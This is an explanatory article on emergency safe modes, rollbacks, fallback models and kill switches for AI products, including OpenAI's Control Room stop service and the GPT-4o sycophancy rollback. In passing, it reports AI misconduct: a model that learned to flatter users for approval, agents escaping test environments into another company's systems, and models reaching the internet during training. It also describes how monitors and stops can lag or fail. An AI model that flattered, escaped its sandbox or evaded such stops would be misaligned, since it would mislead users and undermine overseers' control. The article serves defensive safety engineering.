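# Emergency shutdown and safe modes for AI products: what to fall back to, and when to skip normal review

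## What is a safe mode, and what review does it interrupt?

An emergency safe mode is a restricted state, prepared in advance, that a company switches an AI product into when something has gone wrong and the usual review would take too long. The restriction may cover the whole product or only part of it, such as its ability to browse the web. Spacecraft and nuclear plants had such modes before AI products did. Designers of a safe mode must decide what state the product should fall back to and how much review the switch should get. The second decision is difficult because companies have good reasons to review changes to AI products, and those reasons also apply to emergency changes.

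Suppose a company updates its chatbot on a Friday afternoon, and by nine that evening users are posting screenshots of it telling people with chest pain to rest and see how they feel in the morning. The engineer on call can switch the chatbot off, which stops the bad advice within minutes but also cuts off everyone using it for something else. The engineer can instead restore last week's version, which didn't give this advice but still has whatever faults the update fixed. A third option is to write a new instruction telling the model to send anyone with chest pain to a doctor. That keeps everything else running, but nobody has tested the instruction, and the people who would normally test it are at home until Monday.

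### Safe modes and safe defaults

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers safe mode in entry CP-12. When the system detects certain conditions, it enters a safe mode with certain restrictions, and each organisation specifies both the conditions and the restrictions. NIST intends the entry for critical systems, such as those used in military operations, civilian space operations, nuclear power plants and air traffic control. The mode has to exist beforehand and can start automatically or by hand. It limits what the system may do, for instance to functions that can run on limited power.

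CP-12 does not require a diagnosis or an approval before a system enters safe mode. A separate control, CP-10, covers the return to normal operation and requires recovery to a "known state" within a set time. NIST lists reauthorising the system among the tasks of full restoration, where the organisation's rules require it, and this is the only formal approval in the two controls.

Spacecraft are a clear example. On 4 April 2025 NASA's Juno probe went into safe mode twice during its 71st close pass of Jupiter, according to *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025), a notice from JPL, which manages the mission. Each time the probe rebooted its computer, turned off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth. The team on the ground had to work out the cause, and early on they suspected Jupiter's radiation belts. The instruments stayed off for the rest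 of the flyby, so scientific observations were lost. Juno has entered safe mode unexpectedly four times since it arrived in 2016 and has recovered fully every time. Space telescopes do much the same. In Popular Science's *How 'safe mode' protects space telescopes like Hubble and TESS*, the astronomer Sam Factor explains that a telescope shuts down its non-essential systems when it meets a problem it cannot recover from automatically.

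Juno's own computer detected the anomaly, but when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the machines that run it may detect no fault. Microsoft notes in a 2026 guide to handling AI incidents that traditional security monitoring tracks network traffic, logins and file changes, whereas an AI failure is more likely to appear as odd patterns in the output or a jump in user complaints. Many organisations do not yet collect such signals and may first hear of an incident on social media. The trigger, which is the first blank in the NIST sentence, is therefore harder to specify for an AI product than for a space probe.

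E. Glaser suggested in 1965 that designers should base access on permission rather than exclusion, a rule of thumb in computer security known as fail-safe defaults. The system forbids everything by default and specifies the conditions under which it allows something. This makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permitted actions tends to make the system refuse something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas an error in a list of prohibited actions tends to let something through, which nobody may notice in ordinary use. A safe default is the setting to return to when the current one can no longer be trusted. For an AI agent that can operate other software, this reasoning suggests a short list of approved tools rather than a long list of banned ones.

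A related choice is what a product does when the system that controls it breaks. It can fail closed, denying activity until control returns, or fail open, allowing activity to continue. The Coder Cafe, a software engineering newsletter by a Google engineer, describes failing closed as putting control ahead of availability and failing open as the reverse. If a chatbot passes every draft answer through a separate safety filter and the filter crashes, failing closed means users get no answers until the filter is back, while failing open means they get unfiltered ones. Failing closed is often the cautious option, but a product that people depend on can also do harm by not answering.

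### The steps of normal review

Normal review is the series of tests, sign-offs and gradual release that a change usually goes through before it reaches all users. OpenAI described its own review process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

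The company first runs offline evaluations, which test a candidate model on prepared datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. These catch a decline in anything that someone has thought to measure. Experienced staff also talk to the model to find problems the scores miss. Next come safety evaluations, which can block a launch. In 2025 these focused mostly on harm that malicious users could do, but also covered the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Frontier models get further tests for severe dangers, including help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave. The company then gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings and usage with those of people on the old version. Someone then decides whether to launch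 based on all these results.

In April 2025, offline evaluations of OpenAI's new model generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have resolved their concern, and it launched the model based on the evaluation and A/B test results. It later called this the wrong decision.

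The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff then monitored feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday they could clearly see a problem that the earlier steps had missed. A staged rollout releases a change to a small share of users first and widens only if nothing breaks. This works if the release widens more slowly than faults show up. Here the rollout took two days and staff needed about two more to recognise the fault, so the change had already been fully released.

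OpenAI does not give the length of its pre-launch tests. Some figures come from a rival's mishaps. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in the company's coding assistant in the spring of 2026 to three changes, each of which had got past some form of review:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users disliked the trade, and the company reversed it on 7 April, after 34 days.
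- On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Finding the cause took over a week, and the repair came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong. A broader set of evaluations later included one that showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

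An engineer who skips normal review therefore gives up a check that already misses some problems. The third change matters most for emergencies because it was a few lines in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any conversation. The engineer on that Friday night would be tempted to write just that kind of change. Harmful lines can get through weeks of testing, so they can also get through ten minutes of thought. The measured harm was modest, but Anthropic still committed to running a broad set of evaluations on every system prompt change to Claude Code. For any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, it added gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before going further. The published commitment has no exception for emergencies.

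### Stopping, reverting and fixing

"Fixing" an AI product in an emergency can mean several different actions, and the case for review differs for each.

Stopping means turning off the product, or the part of it that is doing harm. A team can do this without first working out what went wrong. A reviewer would have little to test, because the stopped part produces no output. The main remaining question is who will be harmed by losing it.

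Reverting, or rollback, replaces the current version with a known-good one, meaning an earlier model, prompt or configuration that has already run in service without the fault. Its service record is a substitute for much of normal review. The record is imperfect evidence, because other software may have changed since then and the old version may have the same weakness, undiscovered. Rollback can also be slow. OpenAI took around 24 hours to fully restore the earlier GPT-4o, which it attributed to keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems.

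A new fix has no track record, and Microsoft explains why fixes to AI products are also hard to test. In ordinary software, the same input produces the same bad output, so an engineer can find the defect, patch it and show that the output has changed. A model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, so one good answer is weak evidence that a fix worked. Microsoft therefore recommends monitoring the product under varied conditions for a sustained period after a repair.

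The same guide divides the response into stages. Responders contain the harm while they are still investigating its cause. Within the first hour, they try to reduce active harm by blocking inputs known to cause problems, applying filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for wider patterns and extend those measures to thousands of related items, mostly through automation. Changes to the model or its classifiers come later and may take as long as they need.

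This is sensible, but the first hour mixes different kinds of action. Restricting access is a stop, while a filter written at midnight is a small new fix that could easily block the wrong things or miss what it should block. OpenAI's response in 2025 was a similar mix. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, which was a new fix, and on Monday it began the rollback, a slower but better-tested remedy. It did not take the model offline. By the company's account, the prompt change quickly relieved much of the problem while the rollback got under way.

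### Bypass, expedited review and blanket stops

Bypass means acting before any review, whether or not a review follows. If the engineer shuts the chatbot down at nine and explains the decision to colleagues on Monday, that is a bypass with review afterwards. Expedited review comes before the action, but it is shorter than usual or involves fewer people. For example, the engineer might call one colleague, who reads the proposed instruction and tests it on fifty questions about chest pain before it goes live.

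Both terms concern timing, whereas a blanket stop is defined by its breadth. It halts a whole class of activity at once, while individual review examines each change, workload or customer separately. For example, a company could switch off all medical conversations in a blanket stop, or it could individually review its business customers to see which have their own safeguards. A company can also do one and then the other. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, after a security incident, the company paused all research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then decided workload by workload which could resume.

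People disagree about whether emergency changes in general should skip review or get a faster one, and the answer may differ between a stop and a new fix.

### An early framework for AI developers

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, was one of the first systematic proposals for what AI developers should do when testing before release has failed and a dangerous model is already in use. Its term "deployment correction" means any restriction on a released model, from blocking one user to destroying the model. The proposal covers only models that people reach through an interface the developer controls, because a developer can no longer enforce such restrictions once anyone can download the model.

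O'Brien and colleagues adapted their four stages from NIST's guide to computer security incidents. In the first stage, preparation, the developer works out what might go wrong, sets triggers, writes a response plan that says who may decide what, and agrees on fallbacks with customers whose services depend on the model. In the second, monitoring and analysis, staff gather data on the triggers and sort real incidents from false alarms and from approved tests that look like attacks. The third, execution, consists of containment and remediation. Containment limits the spread of the harm, perhaps by disabling an account, and remediation removes the cause, which may mean changing the model and testing it at length. In the last stage, recovery and follow-up, the developer decides whether and how to restore service, ideally with outside testers involved, and examines why its earlier checks missed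 the problem. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe.

One of their invented scenarios resembles the engineer's Friday night problem on a larger scale. In the early hours, a model starts giving answers unrelated to what users asked. When more than 3% of responses are unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. The fault continues for those customers. By five in the morning the security team suspects a hack, and both the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the playbook and orders an emergency shutdown without further authorisation, citing the level of risk, the scale of the problem and its unknown cause.

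That bypasses normal review, but part of the review had already taken place, because somebody had decided in advance what a team leader may do at five in the morning. How reassuring this is depends on the playbook, and the proposal gives little detail about it. O'Brien and colleagues say that a plan must define who has the authority to act, and that corrections should happen when, and only when, they are needed. They leave it to developers to decide how to divide that authority.

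Three years later, the playbooks still needed developing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank the work that would most improve AI security. Developing incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance.

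## What should an AI product fall back to?

During an incident, responders can only choose among measures that the company has already built. O'Brien and colleagues grouped the options into five types in 2023: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people may use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, restrictions on what people may use it for, and shutdown. They wanted developers to combine these according to the danger. For example, filtering outputs might suit a model that reveals designs for pathogens, while an hourly cap on outputs might slow the mass production of misinformation.

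In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting models in use, and found that fifteen are based on technology that a major provider already runs commercially. They vary greatly in how well they withstand attack. The ratings assume that whoever runs the model cooperates, as is normally the case when a company restricts its own product.

### From new instructions to full withdrawal

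These are the main fallbacks, roughly from mildest to most drastic. The speeds are estimates for a company that has already prepared the measure, except the one for rollback, which OpenAI has published.

| Fallback | How fast it acts | What it removes | What it cannot cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions to the model | Minutes to hours | Some of the unwanted behaviour | A tendency that comes from training |
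| Stricter filters | Minutes for a stricter setting, days or weeks for a new filter | Requests or answers of a known kind | Harm that nobody has taught the filter to recognise |
| Tools or features switched off | Minutes | The model's ability to act, such as running code | Bad advice in plain text |
| Requests routed to a weaker model | Immediately, for each request | The stronger model's extra ability in chosen subjects | Faults that both models share |
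| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Everything the update changed, good or bad | Faults older than the update |
| Service for selected customers only | Minutes to hours | Everyone else's access | Faults that harm the remaining customers |
| Full withdrawal | Minutes to hours | All use through the company's service | Harm already done, and copies held elsewhere |

A company can change a model's instructions quickly because the system prompt is only text, so replacing it doesn't require retraining. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes an October 2024 plan for responding to a new jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. If no patch is ready, the company would adjust the model's prompt to reinforce its safety rules. But a new prompt doesn't remove any of the model's abilities, and a user who has persuaded the model to ignore one set of rules may persuade it to ignore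 another. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about retraining with human feedback, which steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them.

A filter works outside the model and blocks certain requests or answers. Many filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to recognise a particular kind of content. Making an existing classifier stricter is quick, but a new kind of misuse may require a new one. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards. In response, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic announced the classifier 18 days after the government ordered restrictions on the model. The new classifier also flags more harmless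 requests during routine coding and debugging.

Switching off tools matters most for agents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest stopping a model from browsing the web or calling other software, and limiting its autonomy so that it can answer questions but not carry out tasks or set itself new goals. A developer can also shorten the model's memory of a conversation or reset sessions after a certain number of prompts. An agent that has been deleting the wrong files can't delete any more once it loses access to them. But none of this would help the engineer whose chatbot is telling people with chest pain to rest, and removing web access might make its advice worse if it had been looking up medical guidance there.

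A company that restricts customers can block known offenders, or it can cut off everyone except an approved list. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, users build agents on a company's model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company reduces the number of prompts customers can send each hour, but exempts approved customers whose work affects safety, such as emergency services. In another scenario, someone leaks a powerful model, and people use it to devise attacks that get past another company's filters. That company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but decides that attackers could hack into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws its model from everyone.

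To restrict only some customers, a company also has to be able to identify them. When a government order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, Anthropic suspended it for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Full withdrawal may include earlier versions if nobody knows whether reverting to one would solve the problem. O'Brien and colleagues also include cutting power to the machines, destroying the model, and banning its return until an independent review approves it. Companies had already withdrawn whole models before 2023. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few other products depended on either so soon after launch, but O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate more to withdraw a model once many customers had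 built on it.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI used two of these fallbacks, one after the other, when an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback and memory and to add fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that the combination may have made the model sycophantic.

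In one of the changes, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Reward signals are scores that push a model in training towards some answers and away from others. Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of the chatbot changes over time.

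Some of the evidence in the A/B test before launch came from the same buttons. A test that counts thumbs-ups is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to get them by flattery. OpenAI's expert testers had a better chance of catching it, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

The update began reaching users on 24 April and the rollback finished around 29 April, so some users had the new model for about five days. OpenAI knew for the last day or two of that time that the model was faulty.

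OpenAI first changed the system prompt on Sunday night. This was faster than the day-long rollback because it didn't change the model itself, but for the same reason it could only reduce the problem. OpenAI gives no figure for how much flattery remained. The rollback removed the retrained model, along with any improvements the update had made to memory and to how current its data was.

The earlier version may also have been somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the main evidence in the earlier version's favor was its record in use. After restoring it, OpenAI still planned to revise its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

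For most of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, another day of flattery was probably tolerable, although OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health. If a chatbot were telling people with chest pain to rest, a day would be far too long to wait for a rollback, so the engineer would have to stop those answers first and roll back afterwards.

### Routing risky requests to a weaker model

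Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, has a fallback that operates all the time. Classifiers check each request. At launch, requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. So did requests that looked like distillation, an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Users see a notice when the switch happens, and early data showed it happening in fewer than 5% of sessions.

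This is a safe mode for part of a product. The classifier's verdict triggers a switch to the weaker model, which is the restricted state, without anyone having to approve it. Because Anthropic designed the safe mode before launch, it could also test it at length. Outside researchers in a paid programme spent over 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

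Anthropic applied the fallback to every biology and cybersecurity topic so that it could offer Fable 5's abilities sooner in all other areas, according to an Anthropic guide for business customers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The fallback therefore replaced some of the work that normal review might otherwise have required before launch.

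The design has changed since then. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company adjusted its safety interventions when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page covering both versions, describes how the switch worked by that month:

- Biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, a newer model, while requests about offensive hacking techniques still go to Opus 4.8.
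- The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch.
- The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, the classifiers may send it to the weaker model again.
- Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.
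- Businesses that build their own products on the model must set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, their software receives a notice that the model has stopped, with no answer from a second model.

The last rule means that when the same trigger fires, a person using Anthropic's own app gets an answer from Opus, but a customer using another company's app may get nothing, depending on how that company programmed it.

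Even with a perfect classifier, routing a request to a weaker model withholds only the abilities that the weaker model lacks. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any of the abilities that set Fable 5 apart. This is a reasonable defence of the original safeguards, but it also means that sending such a request to Opus 4.8 doesn't put the information out of reach unless Opus's own safeguards block it. Routing suits dangers that only the stronger model presents, so it would be a poor remedy for sycophancy, which a weaker model may well have too.

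### Anthropic's promise to replace a dangerous model

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic once promised to replace a whole model with a weaker one if necessary. The policy applied when a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could first approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as those safeguards, such as blocking responses or using a less capable model in a particular domain. Among measures that were safe enough, Anthropic would choose those that changed customers' experience least.

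Anthropic said that if interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the relevant capability threshold. It expected to need to do this rarely. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability set in advance, such as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

The promise does not appear in the main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. An appendix states that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. It commits more firmly to delaying in one situation, when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. When Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, it argued that if one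 developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could become less safe.

Anthropic can still replace a model, and Fable 5 routinely uses a weaker model for particular subjects, a measure the 2025 policy listed as interim. But customers and regulators can no longer point to a written commitment to replace the whole model when lesser measures fail. The argument about competitors is also less convincing for an emergency fallback than for a long pause in development, because a company can serve last month's model for a week without stopping its research.

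Outsiders can learn little more from other companies' policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to predict what they would do or to tell afterwards whether they had kept their word. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may be better prepared than its policy suggests.

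### What makes a default safe?

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the legal power to halt machines and AI systems, observes that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state. For an AI product, the most important properties of a safe state seem to be a tested history, fewer powers and reversibility.

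The main argument for rolling back to an earlier version is that it has already been tested. This argument is strongest when an update introduced the fault, and weaker when the danger comes from outside. In the leaked-model scenario, the company's filters had worked for six months before attackers acquired better tools. Last month's version would presumably have had the same filters and failed in the same way.

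Publishing a security fix can make the old version more dangerous than it was. Suppose Monday's update closes a hole that let strangers read other people's conversations, and the company says so in its release notes. By Friday, the update turns out to give bad medical advice. Rolling it back restores the better advice but reopens the hole. Even if nobody exploited the hole in the year before the update, an attack is more likely now that attackers can read about it in the release notes.

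Fail-safe defaults limit a product's powers so that it has fewer ways to cause harm, but a product can also do harm by withholding help. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. On 7 August 2026 the company announced a narrower classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. For roughly two months before that, apart from the suspension, many people with health questions got answers from a weaker model, which was much better than a refusal. A chatbot that declined every medical question would have even fewer powers, but it would be a bad default for someone having a heart attack.

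Reversibility matters because the person choosing the fallback may be wrong about the cause. A company can delete an instruction it added, loosen a filter or reinstall an update, but it cannot recover a model after destroying every copy. Sometimes, however, a measure works only because it is permanent. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would delete a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it could not protect them from theft even with interim measures such as an isolated network. Any copy kept to make the deletion reversible could still be stolen.

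The choice of fallback should also take into account which mistakes people can undo. Someone with a pulled muscle loses an evening if a cautious chatbot sends them to hospital, but someone having a heart attack may die if a permissive one tells them to rest. The cautious chatbot may therefore be the safer fallback even if it makes more mistakes, although this depends on how many people it sends to hospital unnecessarily.

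No single fallback is best on every criterion, so it makes sense to choose one for each kind of fault and each part of the product. If an update introduced the fault, rollback is usually the best choice, provided engineers have kept applying security fixes to the old version and have tested it with them. If people are misusing an ability, the company can remove it or route the requests elsewhere. When nobody knows the cause, removing abilities is probably better than writing a new fix, at least where users can manage without them.

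In the Friday night chatbot example, the company could have prepared a fixed message months earlier telling people with chest pain to call emergency services, and had doctors check the wording. The engineer could then have switched it on in minutes, left the rest of the chatbot running, and started the slower rollback. The message would be less helpful than a good answer from the model, and it would work only if the software recognised descriptions of chest pain. People describe it in many ways, so the company would need to test the recognition as carefully as the message.

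## How is a stop built so that it works when other systems fail?

In the Friday night example, the engineer can turn on the prepared message only if its switch still works. The fault that spoiled the chatbot's advice may also have taken down the engineer's dashboard or the login system needed to reach it. A stop should therefore depend on as few other systems as possible, and least of all on the product it stops.

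OpenAI announced a stop of this kind on 9 November 2026, in a year when AI agents under test had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every job that uses a model on the company's research machines, and can stop any of them. OpenAI says the service halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene and keeps working when other systems fail. If Control Room goes down, model output stops.

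### How Control Room stops a job

The design has three parts. The workload is the job a researcher wants to run, such as a training experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task. The inference engine runs the trained model and produces its output. The Control Room service keeps the record of which jobs may continue. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the sequence:

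1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room and links the job to an approved safety case.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. The code attaches this identifier to every request it sends to the inference engine.
4. Before producing any output, the engine checks with Control Room that the job may still run.
5. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
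6. The job's code keeps running and can keep sending requests, but the engine refuses them.

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risks of an activity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published six weeks before Control Room, describes them as a goal and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI. OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. This moves some of the review to the start of the job, when there is time for it, and nobody has to repeat it before ordering a stop.

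The sixth step makes the stop more dependable than an instruction telling a program to close itself, which works only if the program is running well enough to carry it out. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the ways a shutdown can fail, because an unresponsive process can indefinitely delay a shutdown that needs its cooperation. Control Room doesn't need the program's cooperation, because even a frozen or badly written program can't get any more output from the model.

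Cutting off a job's output does not undo what the job has already done. If an agent has told a storage system to delete a folder, the deletion goes ahead. Responders may also have to cut the job's network connection or revoke its credentials, two of the alternatives Carlucci and colleagues suggest when a normal shutdown fails.

### Why the check sits with the model

OpenAI put its stop in the inference layer instead of asking each research team to build one into its own code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company considers research code a poor place for critical protections because it is decentralised and changes often. The inference layer has fewer paths through its code, and they are more uniform. If 400 research programs each had their own stop and 1% of those stops were broken, four programs would have no working stop, and nobody would know which four. A single shared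 check can also break, but engineers can test it every day.

The shared check has no effect on a model running on an engine that doesn't use it. OpenAI constantly looks for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

The 35 seconds come from a cache, a store of recent answers that saves looking them up again. Research jobs send so many requests that OpenAI caches permissions instead of having Control Room decide on each request. If someone stops a job just after the system has stored a permission for it, the job can keep getting output until that permission expires. Carlucci and colleagues describe a worse version of this fault, in which someone withdraws a permission but the system keeps using a credential issued earlier. OpenAI has capped the delay at 35 seconds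 and says it is working to bring it down to zero. That would probably make jobs easier to interrupt, since a cache can also keep them running through an outage of a few seconds.

### What failing closed costs

When Control Room is down, the engines deny every request until it is back up. This is called failing closed, and it stops harmless jobs along with dangerous ones. A researcher whose evaluation needed another ten minutes has to wait, and a large training run may leave expensive chips idle. If the people investigating the outage use AI tools that depend on Control Room, they lose those tools too, so they need a way to read the records without a model.

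For research, this tradeoff seems reasonable because a delayed experiment rarely hurts anyone. OpenAI still introduced the rule in stages, starting with research on frontier models. The Insider reported that the rule would extend to other research within days.

Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or the models that OpenAI's customers use. Raj reports OpenAI's explanation that the infrastructure for its public service is more centralised and already has systems for taking a model down when necessary. The 35-second figure therefore doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a model from the public. Failing closed would also be a harder choice for the public service, because a fault in the control system would cut off every user at once.

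### How fast a stop has to be

Carlucci and colleagues took methods of hazard analysis from other safety-critical industries and applied them to an imaginary AI company whose staff use a coding agent. They worked from public documents, so they offer a list of possible failures and have not confirmed that any of them happen in practice. One of their requirements is that detecting a problem and intervening must take less time than the AI system needs to take any action that matters for safety. As a sum:

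detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until harm

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that Control Room's 35 seconds start when the instruction to stop arrives, so they don't include the time someone or something takes to notice the problem and decide to act.

During a training run in September 2026 that did not stop automatically, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If the reviewer then needed ten minutes to decide, the whole response with Control Room in place would take up to 28 minutes and 35 seconds, and the stop itself would take only 35 seconds of that, or 2%. Letting the monitor order the stop would save 13 minutes, far more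 than a faster stop could.

OpenAI now halts work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to a Japanese newspaper report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An automatic stop is easier to justify for internet access than for most faults, because the training environment is supposed to have no connection and any connection shows that something is wrong.

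Whether half an hour is fast enough depends on the danger. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitors, which alerted the security team at a point about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment. The break-in came more than 30 hours after that point, so even a slow response would have been in time. But if an agent can wipe a customer's database in two minutes, a monitor that takes 15 minutes to detect the problem is too slow, however quickly the stop works.

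Carlucci and colleagues suggest that in such cases the company slow the agent down, or hold back its outputs until the people and monitors watching it can catch up. The company could hold every deletion for 30 minutes. Given the response time above, this leaves 85 seconds to spare, which is not much if the person on call is asleep. An hour would be safer, and few users would mind waiting that long for a deletion.

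A chatbot can't delay its answers like this. Bad medical advice can do harm as soon as someone reads it, so a stop that begins with a user's complaint comes too late for the first user and can only limit how many others get the same advice. If 60 people an hour ask about chest pain and the response to the fault takes 28 minutes and 35 seconds, about 29 of them get an answer from the faulty model.

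### Requirements for other products

Most companies have nothing as elaborate as Control Room, but the same principles apply to a small product, starting with independence. Carlucci and colleagues require that nothing in how a company sets up an AI system should prevent a shutdown or rollback at any point. If something does, the company must restore its ability to shut the system down before the system does anything else that matters for safety. The obstacle may be ordinary, such as a stop button behind a login page that runs on the same servers as the chatbot. An engineer can look for such problems by listing everything the stop needs to work, including the network and the engineer's own phone, and checking which items would fail along with the product.

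Even an independent program relies on the hardware it runs on. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told a conference in 2025 that safety work in software assumes the hardware is secure. He wanted kill switches built into AI hardware. Such a switch would give a company a second stop that doesn't share the first one's software. It would probably be cruder, because turning off a machine ends every job on it.

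Each switch should also control as little as possible. Control Room's identifier lets OpenAI stop one job on every engine the job uses while other jobs continue. In July 2026 OpenAI described a narrower switch for models that work unattended for long periods. A monitor can pause a single session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A mistaken pause delays one person by a few minutes, so the monitor can act on fairly weak evidence. In the chatbot example, a switch for medical answers alone would let the engineer act sooner than a switch for the whole product.

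A switch meant to stop only a small part of a system is safe only if its effect really is that limited. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change to a group of machines that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some of the public service. Requests to one model failed more often than usual for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search feature had a high error rate for about 35 minutes. A switch labelled "low-priority work" on those machines could also have disrupted the public service unexpectedly. Carlucci and colleagues also warn of a simpler mistake, in which a confusing screen leads someone to send the right order to the wrong target.

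The task itself must also be designed for interruption, because a sudden stop can leave work half done. If an agent moving customer records is stopped after it deletes the old copy but before it writes the new one, the records are lost. If the agent has to write and check the new copy before it deletes anything, a stop at any point leaves at least one copy intact. Businesses that build on another company's model also need to plan for losing access to it. OpenAI warns customers that it may temporarily revoke access to some models when it detects suspicious cybersecurity activity above a threshold, and that their software will then receive an error message. A customer that has planned for the error can show its users something more helpful.

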